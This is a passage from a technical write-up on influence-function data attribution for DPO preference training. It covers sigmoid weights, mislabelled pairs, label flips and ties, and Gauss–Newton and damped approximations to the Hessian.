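In terms of the log-ratio gap $h = m/\beta$, a pair's gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)(g_w - g_l)$. Raising $\beta$ makes every gradient larger through the leading factor, but it also makes the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ fall sooner as the gap widens.

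At a gap of 0, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.25. At a gap of 20 nats, the same increase cuts the coefficient from 0.012 to 0.00002, a factor of about 500. For any fixed positive gap, the coefficient grows with $\beta$ until the margin reaches about 1.28, then shrinks. These comparisons hold the gap fixed, but training changes it. If annotators split 75 to 25 on a pair of completions, the margin that minimizes the expected loss is $\ln 3$ for any $\beta$, so the gap is 11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.2 nats at $\beta = 0.5$.

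It is easy to count $\beta$ twice by mistake. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes it in the implicit reward and then multiplies by it again inside the sigmoid. Taken literally at $\beta = 0.1$, the paper's formula gives a pair with a margin of 4 a weight of $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$ instead of $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$, and most of the difference in weight between easy and hard pairs disappears.

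### A pair's weight is not its influence

The influence score for removing a pair is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla f^\top H^{-1} J.$$

A pair's influence has two factors, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ and the alignment $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}J$, which depends on the direction and length of the margin gradient and on how much that direction affects the measurement. Suppose a pair with a margin of 4 has an alignment of 100 and a pair with a margin of −4 has an alignment of 1. Multiplying weight by alignment gives 1.8 and 0.98, so the first pair has almost twice the influence even though its weight is 55 times smaller. The alignment, unlike the weight, can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with larger margins tended to have larger influence scores.

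At the start of training, every margin is 0 and every weight is one half, so pairs differ only in their alignment. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the first-order effect of a DPO step on the expected quality of a model's answers for one user. They assume that the gradients of the two completions are roughly at right angles and equally long. Under this assumption, the effect at the start of training is proportional to $\beta/2$ times the difference in quality between the completions, and the factor $\beta/2$ is the same for every pair. A score computed at this point therefore cannot distinguish pairs the model will learn easily from those it will struggle with.

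Later in training the weights differ, and $\sigma(-m)$ is smallest for the pairs that the model ranks most confidently in agreement with the label. Jin and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a gate that plays down ambiguous pairs and emphasises confident ones, which is the opposite of what their formula does.

### Mislabelled and hard pairs

A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model learns from the rest of the data. If this conflict keeps the pair's margin negative, its weight stays between 0.5 and 1. The same is true of a correctly labelled pair that is too hard for the model.

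Such pairs may be common. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20–40% of the annotations in widely used preference datasets are wrong. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with a reward model. In four of them, the model rated the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so the remaining pairs are only suspected errors.

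If a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the wrong pairs end at a margin of −2 while the correct ones end at 3, the wrong pairs have 86% of the total sigmoid weight. If alignments are also similar across the dataset, sorting by the size of the influence score puts the wrong labels at the top. This ranking is useful for finding label errors, but less so for finding which pairs taught the model a behaviour, because the pairs it learned best rank lowest.

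However, a high weight doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the earlier example of a hundred annotators, the 25 votes for B each have a weight of 0.75 and the 75 votes for A each have a weight of 0.25, even though nobody made a mistake. The totals are equal, $25 \times 0.75 = 75 \times 0.25$, because the opposing gradients have to cancel at a minimum of the loss. A low weight doesn't prove that a label is right either, because a large model that trains for long enough can memorise a wrong label, and the weight then falls as it would for any other pair.

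There is a limit to how well anyone can tell the two cases apart. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider an analyst who knows the true margin of a comparison and has to decide from one annotation whether the label is correct or flipped. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|m|}},$$

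which is the sigmoid weight at $|m|$. The table above therefore doubles as a table of error rates: 50% at a true margin of 0, 27% at 1 and 12% at 2. Identifying *every* flipped label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires true margins of order $\log n$. For the 378,000 pairs behind OLMo 2, $\log n$ is about 12.8, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a gap of 128 nats in every pair.

In practice the analyst has only the fitted margins, and Luo and colleagues note that their scale grows as the model sharpens. A fixed cut-off would flag more and more pairs, so they first divide the margins by a robust estimate of their spread. Their method leaves a pair alone if the model agrees with its label, reduces its weight if the model disagrees, and reverses the label if the model disagrees strongly enough. When they flipped 10–30% of the labels in a DPO dataset, the resulting model's win rate did not fall as the share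 of flipped labels rose. Strong disagreement, unlike a margin near zero, is therefore usable evidence that a label is wrong.

### Whether small-margin pairs are noise or signal

Researchers disagree about whether pairs with small margins are worth training on. Qi and colleagues argue that they are the best ones, because among correctly ranked pairs, both the sigmoid weight and the model's uncertainty about the label are greatest when the margin is close to zero. They computed implicit reward gaps with a model already trained on preferences, then trained separate models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Across four datasets, their method beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on all the data in over 67.5% of cases.

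The paper's argument is weaker than its result, because it places the largest weight, one half, at a gap of zero, which is true only if no gap is negative. For negative gaps, which the paper sets aside as undesirable, the weight keeps rising towards 1. Yet the ranking uses the signed gap, so it selects the most badly misranked pairs first. The paper also counts $\beta$ twice, but this leaves the ranking unchanged. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) argues more modestly that pairs with small margins are valuable because the model may not have learned them yet.

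Other results favour large margins:

- *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) filters out overly difficult examples and reports more accurate rankings and larger margins on test pairs.
- *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compares selection rules for image models, using a reward model's margins. Training on each prompt's largest-margin pair was faster and ended better than training on all six pairs, and the smallest-margin pair did worst.
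- *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves a tighter bound on convergence when the sampled pairs have large margins in both reward and model probability.

Part of the disagreement is over terminology. *Less is More* (2025) found almost no correlation between implicit margins and the margins of an external reward model on any of four datasets, so a pair that is ambiguous by the external margin can have almost any sigmoid weight. Terminology doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. The filtering method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measures difficulty by the DPO loss on held-out pairs. This loss rises as the implicit margin falls, so the method discards much the same kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep.

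Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, take a middle position. They treat a pair as harder when the rating scores of its two answers are closer together. The gap is below 1.0 for about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. The hard pairs became useful when they instead used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

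That result is consistent with the distinction between a pair's weight and its gradient's alignment. A pair with an implicit margin near zero has a weight of about one half whether it is informative or mislabelled, so we can't tell from the weight whether its gradient improves the model. Changing the loss changes the gradient's direction, and training on the same text can then improve the model.

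### The final checkpoint and the whole run

A score from the final checkpoint can miss a pair that shaped the model early. If a pair's margin is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at five evenly spaced points in training, its average weight is about 0.19, but its final weight is 0.018. A pair whose margin stays at 0 throughout has 28 times as much final weight as the first pair, but only 2.6 times as much average weight.

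The following derivation shows where the average comes from. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$, the pair's own term moves the parameters by $\eta_t\,\sigma(-m_t)J_t/N$. Over the whole run its direct contribution is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \eta_t\,\sigma(-m_t)\,J_t.$$

This sum includes the pair's weights throughout training, while the final-checkpoint score includes only the last one. Learning rates usually decay, so the early weights count for more. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the five points, the weighted average rises from 0.19 to 0.31. The sum does not account for later steps, which may amplify or undo the pair's early contribution.

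An even climb from 0 to 4 is a simplification. If only the pair's own gradient moved its margin, and $J$ stayed constant, the margin would grow at a rate $k\,\sigma(-m)$ for some constant $k$. Starting from zero, this gives

$$m + e^m - 1 = kt.$$

The margin reaches 1 at $kt = 2.7$ but 4 only at $kt = 57.6$, so the pair has a small weight for most of the run. Its average weight over time is $4/57.6$, or 0.07, about four times the final weight. Other pairs with similar gradients can make the margin grow faster.

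The final-checkpoint score would still be correct if training reached a unique minimum, because the final parameters would not depend on the path taken. (The inverse curvature in the score also offsets part of the shrinkage.) If training stops before that minimum, the path can matter, and an early gradient can still affect the parameters after the pair's weight has fallen close to zero. Zhang and colleagues recompute their scores at the checkpoint after each epoch, which at least shows how the ranking changes as the margins grow.

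### Removing a pair, flipping it and calling it a tie

Removing a pair takes away a gradient of $-\sigma(-m)J$. Flipping its label does something different. The flipped pair has margin $-m$ and loss $-\log\sigma(-m)$, whose gradient is $\sigma(m)J$. The change from the old gradient to the new one is

$$\sigma(m)J - \big(-\sigma(-m)J\big) = \big[\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m)\big]J = J,$$

because the two sigmoids always add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues prove this identity for DPO and similar ones for related losses. The predicted effect of a flip is therefore $-\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}J$, which the margin no longer shrinks.

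A third option is to relabel the pair as a tie by averaging its loss over both labels. Moya and colleagues show that the gradient of a tie is $\frac12\tanh(m/2)\,J$. Since $\frac12\tanh(m/2)$ equals $\frac12 - \sigma(-m)$, replacing the original pair with a tie changes the gradient by exactly half of $J$. Each intervention in the table below has a predicted effect of $-\frac{c}{N}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}J$, with a different coefficient $c$.

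| Intervention | Coefficient $c$ | At $m = -4$ | At $m = 0$ | At $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pair | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Relabel it as a tie | $\frac12$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flip its label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a tie between the same completions | $\frac12\tanh(m/2)$ | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

Flipping a pair's label has $1 + e^m$ times the effect of removing the pair, where $m$ is the reward margin. The two effects are almost equal at a margin of −4, but at a margin of 4 flipping has about 56 times the effect. In the example with a hundred annotators, the predicted change in $\theta$ is −0.0133 for deleting a vote for A and −0.0533, four times as large, for switching that vote to B. Switching it actually changes $\theta$ by −0.0526.

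Ranking pairs by the effect of flipping their labels can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by the effect of removal. Removing a pair that the model has learned thoroughly may seem to matter little, yet flipping its label could do considerable damage. The predicted effect of a flip is only a first-order estimate. It is least reliable for the flipped pair's own margin when the model is flexible enough to memorise the new label, since that margin may then change a lot.

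Adding a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers. Otherwise, the tie's gradient grows with the size of the margin before levelling off. Moya and colleagues prove that, under a Gaussian model of the differences between answers, an analyst who sees only the margins should choose the ties with the largest absolute margins. Even then, a particular tie can increase the model's reliance on irrelevant features instead of reducing it, because the tie's alignment may not have the same sign as its margin.

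The flip identity also shows how random label noise affects the gradient. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected gradient for a pair whose correct label is certain changes from $-\sigma(-m)J$ to $-\big(\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\big)J$. Noise adds $\varepsilon J$ at every margin, while the clean gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so the two cancel at $m = \ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With 20% noise, this margin is 1.39, assuming the model cannot memorise individual labels.

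### Sigmoid weights on the query side

The measurement can bring in sigmoid weights of its own. Let it be the average DPO loss on $M$ held-out pairs, with margins $m_q$ and margin gradients $J_q$. Its gradient is $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_q \sigma(-m_q)J_q$, and the influence score for removing a training pair becomes

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_q \sigma(-m_q)\,\sigma(-m)\;J_q^\top H^{-1}J.$$

Zhang and colleagues use this product of weights, with the identity matrix in place of $H$. If the training pair and a query pair both have margins of 4, the product is 0.0003. If both have margins of −4, it is 0.96, about 3,000 times as large.

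Held-out loss thus concentrates the score on the query pairs that the model gets wrong, including any that are mislabelled. If nine query pairs have a margin of 3 and a tenth, mislabelled pair has a margin of −2, the mislabelled pair has two thirds of the total query weight. Training pairs that push the model toward the wrong label then look helpful.

Measuring the average margin gives all ten query pairs equal weight, but the average can rise because a few margins that are already large grow further. When Zhang and colleagues continued training on the top third of their pairs by influence score, the loss on test pairs fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. They attribute this to a minority of pairs whose margins became very large, which barely lowered the loss, while the margins of many other pairs shrank.

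## The curvature of the loss and the Gauss–Newton approximation

An influence score depends on the inverse of the Hessian $H$, so replacing $H$ with a rough substitute can change how the preference pairs rank. Almost every practical method uses a substitute, because the exact Hessian of a language model is too large to store and may have no usable inverse.

### Two sources of curvature

The gradient of one pair's loss is $-\sigma(-m)J$, and both factors depend on the parameters. By the product rule, one part of the second derivative comes from the sigmoid weight and the other from the margin gradient. The derivative of $-\sigma(-m)$ with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule multiplies this by $J^\top$. The derivative of $J$ is $\nabla^2 m$, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. Together,

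$$\nabla^2 \ell = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,J J^\top \;-\; \sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2 m.$$

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula in terms of $s = -m$. The Hessian $H$ is the average of this matrix over all training pairs.

The $JJ^\top$ part, called the Gauss–Newton term, exists because the logistic loss is a curved function of the margin. Along a direction $v$ it contributes $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)(J^\top v)^2$, which is never negative and is zero if moving along $v$ leaves the margin unchanged. A single pair therefore adds Gauss–Newton curvature in only one direction. The weight $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ peaks at ¼ when the margin is 0.

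The margin-curvature term, which contains $\nabla^2 m$, exists because the margin is a nonlinear function of the parameters. If the margin curves upwards along some direction, this term contributes downward curvature to the loss. It can therefore make the Hessian indefinite, meaning that the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

The margin has no curvature in a log-linear model, which sets $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y) - \log Z_\theta(x)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features. Each log-probability is curved through $\log Z_\theta(x)$, but the two completions in a pair have the same prompt, so this term cancels in the margin. The margin is then linear in $\theta$ and $\nabla^2 m = 0$. Moya and colleagues use this case to compute scores exactly, with 20 parameters and no damping. Their code produces a score only if the Hessian is positive definite.

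Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Zhu and Cangelosi note that when training stops early or the objective is not convex, the true Hessian is often singular or indefinite. The usual remedy is to drop the margin-curvature term and add damping, which gives $G + \lambda I$ with

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,J_i J_i^\top.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any $\lambda > 0$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes replacing the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$ as standard practice.

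### The Gauss–Newton matrix as Fisher information

$G$ also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the model relabels a pair itself, drawing $a = 1$ (the original label) with probability $\sigma(m)$ and $a = 0$ (the opposite label) otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability of the drawn label is $(a - \sigma(m))J$. Its mean is zero, and the variance of $a$ is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, so the expected outer product of this gradient with itself is

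$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\sigma(m))^2\big]\,JJ^\top = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,JJ^\top.$$

This is the Fisher information of a Bradley–Terry label, a measure of how much can be learned about the parameters from one label. If the model can predict a label almost with certainty, the label provides little information and its pair adds little curvature.

The identity requires labels drawn from the model. Using the dataset's label instead gives the gradient outer product $\sigma(-m)^2 JJ^\top$, often called the empirical Fisher matrix. This is $e^{-m}$ times the Gauss–Newton term, so it is about 55 times too small at a margin of 4 and 55 times too large at −4. The difference affects existing tools such as the one in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which scores preference pairs for reward models, whose loss has the same logistic form. It approximates the inverse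 Hessian with DataInf, which builds its curvature estimate from gradients at the dataset's labels.

A third matrix, the policy Fisher matrix $I$, comes from sampling completions instead of preference labels. It measures how much the model's distribution over answers changes when the parameters move. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use it alongside a pairwise matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $JJ^\top$ over the compared pairs. They prove that, with $n$ labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one scales with $\mathrm{tr}(I\Sigma^\dagger)/n$, where $\Sigma^\dagger$ is a pseudo-inverse. The two matrices are not interchangeable, because $\Sigma$ measures how well the comparisons determine the parameters, while $I$ measures how much the remaining error affects the model's answers. When they chose 175 comparisons of film-review completions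 by the trace criterion, the resulting GPT-2 models achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than models trained on an arbitrary choice.

### Why a good fit does not justify the approximation

The usual defence of the Gauss–Newton matrix is that the term it omits vanishes once the model fits its data. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) gives the argument in general form. The omitted term multiplies the second derivatives of the model's outputs by the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs. This slope is close to zero when a prediction is nearly perfect.

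The argument for the Gauss–Newton approximation works well for a squared loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, penalises $t^2$, where $t$ is the difference between a pair's log-ratio gap and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. Gorbatovski and colleagues derive its Hessian as $2(\nabla t\,\nabla t^\top + t\,\nabla^2 t)$. The approximation omits $t\,\nabla^2 t$, which vanishes as $t$ approaches zero, and keeps $\nabla t\,\nabla t^\top$, which is not scaled by $t$.

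DPO is different, because both of its terms contain $\sigma(-m)$. As the margin grows, they shrink together, and so the whole Hessian flattens over long training. What matters for the approximation is their ratio. Writing $J = \beta(g_w - g_l)$ and taking $\beta$ out of $\nabla^2 m$ as well gives

$$\nabla^2\ell = \beta^2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,(g_w-g_l)(g_w-g_l)^\top - \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2\!\big(\log\pi_w - \log\pi_l\big).$$

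The scalar weight of the omitted term is $1/(\beta\sigma(m))$ times that of the Gauss–Newton term. At $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is 20 when the margin is 0 and about 11 when it is 2, and it never falls below 10 however well the model fits the pair. The ratio is much larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, about 84 at a margin of −2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is 4 at a margin of 0 and never falls below 2.

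Given these numbers, a low training loss is no evidence for the approximation. The omitted matrix need not be 20 times as large as the retained one, however, because the gradient difference $g_w - g_l$ is a sum over many tokens, and its outer product can be large enough to outweigh its smaller scalar weight.

A better argument is that the margin-curvature terms can have either sign and so can cancel across pairs, whereas the Gauss–Newton terms cannot. In the example with a hundred annotators, suppose the margin $\theta$ were a nonlinear function of some underlying parameters. The 75 votes for A would contribute $-75 \times 0.25$ times its second derivative, and the 25 votes for B would contribute $+25 \times 0.75$ times it, which add up to zero. The Gauss–Newton matrix would then equal the Hessian at the minimum, even though every vote still has a substantial gradient.

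Han and colleagues' decomposition of the Hessian averages over the possible labels. The term that Gauss–Newton omits therefore has a weight equal to the model's label probability minus the true probability, which is zero at the true parameters. For a single recorded label, the weight is $\sigma(m) - 1 = -\sigma(-m)$, which isn't zero. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so the omitted terms can cancel only between different pairs whose margins curve in similar ways. This may work well in directions that many pairs constrain, but there is no cancellation in a direction that only one pair constrains.

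### When the margin is nearly linear

If neither fit nor cancellation makes the omitted term small, the approximation is accurate only if $\nabla^2 m$ itself is small, meaning the margin is nearly linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues list one regime where theory predicts similar behavior, that of very wide networks trained with a small learning rate, whose outputs stay close to a first-order expansion around the starting point. Fine-tuned language models may or may not behave this way.

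Short fine-tuning makes near-linearity more plausible. If training moves the parameters by $\Delta$ from the reference model, where the margin is 0, the margin becomes approximately

$$m \approx J_{\text{ref}}^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\nabla^2 m\,\Delta.$$

Halving $\Delta$ halves the linear part and quarters the quadratic part. A small $\beta$ makes the approximation less accurate because it raises the relative weight of the omitted term and requires the model to move further to reach the same margin.

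It is less obvious how well the Gauss–Newton approximation holds under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. The low-rank restriction leaves fewer directions in which the margin can curve. But the product $BA$ is not linear in its two factors, so even a margin that depended linearly on $W$ would have nonzero second derivatives between the entries of $A$ and those of $B$. The usual initialisation, $B = 0$, reduces this problem because the gradient for $A$ is then also zero at the start. $A$ therefore moves slowly at first, and the margin is close to linear in $B$ as long as $A$ stays near its initial value. The Gauss–Newton matrix is thus well suited to a short LoRA run with a moderate $\beta$, provided that the margin is nearly linear in $W$ over the range of the weight update.

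An analyst can partly check the Gauss–Newton approximation. If the margin is linear in the parameters, $J$ is constant, so comparing a pair's margin gradient before and after training shows how much the margin bent along the training path. This gives little information about other directions. A more relevant check compares $Hv$ with $Gv$ for $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, the direction that the influence score uses. $Hv$ can be computed without storing $H$.

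### Margins or token logits as the output

A Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output and discards the curvature of the output with respect to the parameters. DPO allows at least two reasonable choices of output, and they give different matrices.

Taking the scalar margin as the output gives the $G$ defined above. $G$ is positive semidefinite because the logistic loss is convex in the margin.

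The alternative is to use the token logits, as most work on language models does. For ordinary next-token training this is safe, because the loss $-\log p$ is convex in the logits. DPO also contains $+\log p$ for every token of the rejected completion, which is concave. Let $F_w$ and $F_l$ be the softmax curvature matrices for the tokens of the two completions, each positive semidefinite, and let $u$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_w - \log\pi_l$ with respect to all the logits. The Hessian of the pair's loss with respect to the logits is

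$$\beta^2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,uu^\top + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(F_w - F_l).$$

The minus sign in front of $F_l$ can produce negative curvature. For example, if a token of the rejected completion has two possible values, each with probability ½, then at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0, the $uu^\top$ part contributes 0.0006 to the curvature along that token's logit and the softmax part contributes −0.0125. If the same token were in the chosen completion, the softmax part would contribute +0.0125 and the $uu^\top$ part would be unchanged.

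$F_w$ and $F_l$ cancel wherever the model predicts a token of each completion from the same context. This covers any shared opening and the first token at which the completions differ. The two choices of output therefore agree for a pair of single-word answers, and any disagreement comes from tokens after the first difference.

The logit version keeps more of the true Hessian because it retains the curvature of the softmax. But it may need heavy damping before it can be inverted safely, and safe inversion was the reason for replacing the Hessian. Moya and colleagues use the margin version for their language models.

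Kronecker-factored methods make it practical to approximate the curvature for large networks. In a linear layer, each token's contribution to the weight gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two vectors as independent and approximates each layer's curvature by a Kronecker product of their second-moment matrices, which are small enough to invert separately. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of that product and re-estimates the curvature along each one.

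Implementations built for next-token loss sample tokens from the model's predictions and backpropagate their log-probabilities. On preference data, the same code estimates how sensitive the token predictions are to the parameters. Chosen and rejected tokens both contribute positive curvature, so the matrix is invertible after damping, but it is not a Gauss–Newton matrix of the DPO loss under either choice of output. It lacks the weights $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, and it treats tokens one at a time, so contributions from text that the two completions share do not cancel. In the earlier example with a shared gradient of squared length 100, this matrix assigns large curvature to a direction in which the pair's margin doesn't change.

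The derivation of the Fisher identity suggests correcting EK-FAC by sampling preference labels instead of tokens. One can draw a label $a$ that is 1 with probability $\sigma(m)$ and 0 otherwise, backpropagate through both completions together to get the gradient $(a - \sigma(m))J$, and use this summed gradient to measure the curvature along EK-FAC's eigenvectors. The eigenvectors would still depend on a factorisation that treats inputs and output gradients as independent.

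### How inverse curvature restores well-fitted pairs

A well-fitted pair has a small sigmoid weight, but its curvature is small too, so inverting $G$ can cancel the shrinkage.

Take the pair's own margin as the measurement, and define its leverage as

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\;J^\top G^{\dagger}J,$$

the share of the curvature along its direction that the pair supplies itself, a number between 0 and 1. The dagger denotes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no curvature. Substituting $h$ into the influence score gives

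$$\text{predicted change in } m \text{ on removal} = -\frac{\sigma(-m)}{N}\,J^\top G^\dagger J = -\frac{h}{\sigma(m)}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ cancels. If no other pair constrains the direction, $h = 1$ and the predicted drop is $1/\sigma(m)$, which is 2 at a margin of 0, 1.14 at 2 and 1.02 at 4. However well the model fits the pair, the prediction never falls below 1. The same effect applies to other measurements. If $\nabla f$ equals $0.3J$ plus a component that this pair does not affect, the predicted change in $f$ is $-0.3/\sigma(m)$.

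The example with a hundred annotators has only one parameter, and every vote has the same curvature, so each vote has a leverage of 1/100. The predicted drop in a vote's own margin is then $0.01/0.75 = 0.0133$ for a vote for A and $0.01/0.25 = 0.04$ for a vote for B, which matches the direct calculation.

The leverages sum to the rank of $G$, so their average is the rank divided by the number of pairs. Han and colleagues analyse a tabular model in which each completion has its own parameter. The pairs then form a graph with completions as nodes, and the pairwise matrix is $\beta^2$ times the graph's Laplacian. With four completions and all six comparisons, the rank is 3 and the average leverage is ½. A comparison that is the only link between two groups of completions has a leverage of 1.

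The margin gradients of a dataset of 378,000 pairs span at most 378,000 of the billions of dimensions in a large model's parameter space. If no pair's margin gradient is a linear combination of the others, every pair has a leverage of 1. Exact inversion would then assign each well-fitted pair almost the same effect on its own margin, and the differences between scores would come from the measurement's gradient.

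The prediction of about 1 can be wrong, and the true change can depend on the margin. Suppose a pair has a margin of 4, no other pair affects its direction in parameter space, the margin is linear in the parameters, and training starts from the reference model. Retraining without the pair leaves its margin at 0, a drop of 4, where the formula predicts 1.02. Flipping the label takes the margin to −4, a drop of 8, but the formula predicts a drop of $1/(\sigma(m)\sigma(-m))$, or about 57. The loss has so little curvature at a margin of 4 that a local estimate cannot describe changes this large.

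The empirical Fisher matrix is worse still. Its weight is $\sigma(-m)^2$, so without damping, the predicted drop in a pair's margin when that pair is removed is $1/\sigma(-m)$. This drop is about 56 at a margin of 4 and grows as the fit improves.

### Damping brings the shrinkage back

With damping, the predicted drop for a pair that has a direction to itself becomes

$$\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(m)\sigma(-m) + d}, \qquad d = \frac{N\lambda}{\|J\|^2},$$

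where $d$ measures the damping on the same scale as the pair's own curvature weight, which is at most 0.25.

| Reward margin $m$ | No damping | $d = 0.05$ | $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8.39 | 5.68 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.0025 |

Without damping, the predicted effect halves between margins of 0 and 6. With $d = 0.05$ it falls by a factor of 35, and with $d = 1$ by a factor of 162. The sigmoid weight alone falls by a factor of 202, so strong damping gives nearly the same scaling as ignoring curvature. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether well-learned pairs can rank near the top.

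Moya and colleagues set the damping for their LoRA models to 5% of the largest eigenvalue of $G$, which they estimate from 1,000 pairs. Suppose all 1,000 margin gradients have equal length and a curvature weight of ¼, and a tenth of each squared length lies along one common direction while the rest lies along a direction unique to that pair. The largest eigenvalue then comes from the common direction, and the damping is about 5.6 times the curvature along any of the unique directions. Here $d$ is about 1.3, slightly beyond the last column of the table. A matrix estimated from 1,000 pairs has a rank of at most 1,000, so in every remaining direction the only curvature is the damping. In those directions, the full sigmoid shrinkage still applies to a pair outside the sample.

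A penalty applied during training is different from damping, though both add a multiple of the identity. Moya and colleagues trained their small network with an L2 penalty of weight 0.01, and they rightly count it as part of the Hessian before damping. For a linear margin with its own direction and a penalty on distance from the reference model, $d = \sigma(-m)/m$ at the minimum. The predicted drop on removal is then $m/(1 + m\,\sigma(m))$. At a margin of 0.5 it is 0.38, against a true drop of 0.5, but at a margin of 4 it is 0.81, against a true drop of 4. The first-order estimate therefore understates the effect of a strongly fitted pair with its own direction, even with the correct matrix and a proper minimum.

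### Experiments on curvature quality

A more accurate Hessian may not give better influence scores, because the local estimate can be poor even when the inverse is exact. Hong and colleagues tested whether accuracy helps on small fully connected networks that classify 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits, with 1,617 training images. They computed scores using five matrices: the exact Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version that keeps only the blocks within each layer, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To evaluate the scores, they retrained networks on subsets of the data, about 5,000 times per setting, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

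More accurate matrices generally gave better scores, roughly in the order listed. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in quality from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to layer blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% |
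| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The paper's text treats these figures as percentage points of lost correlation, but they are shares, since each column adds up to 100 before rounding. After 10 epochs, omitting the second derivatives of the outputs accounted for only 3.5% of the numerical error in the matrix but most of the lost quality. Late in training, this omission hardly mattered, and the five methods performed more similarly.

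Hong and colleagues explain the improvement by the usual argument about good fits. But with cross-entropy, the standard loss for such classifiers, both parts of the Hessian shrink together as the fit improves, as they do with the DPO loss. The improvement could also come from cancellation between examples or from their numerical method, which discards every direction with curvature below $10^{-4}$. They used no damping, so their results don't show how damping interacts with these simplifications.

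A second 2025 paper, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, keeps the Gauss–Newton matrix and improves the inversion instead. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, solving the damped system more accurately than EK-FAC improved attribution across several architectures. Approximation errors made after the Gauss–Newton step are therefore worth reducing, but the result cannot show how much attribution accuracy is lost in that step itself.

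Neither paper tested the DPO loss. The 10-epoch column is not necessarily the most relevant to DPO, even though a DPO run often lasts only one epoch, as Gorbatovski and colleagues' did. Their run started from a pretrained model, while Hong and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so early training means something different in the two cases. The DPO-specific ratio of $1/(\beta\sigma(m))$ suggests that using $G$ would degrade the scores more at small $\beta$, but a nearly linear margin would remove this effect. Comparing scores from the exact Hessian and from $G$ on a small DPO model, at several values of $\beta$, would show which effect dominates there.

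## What happens when training has no minimum, and what the reference model changes

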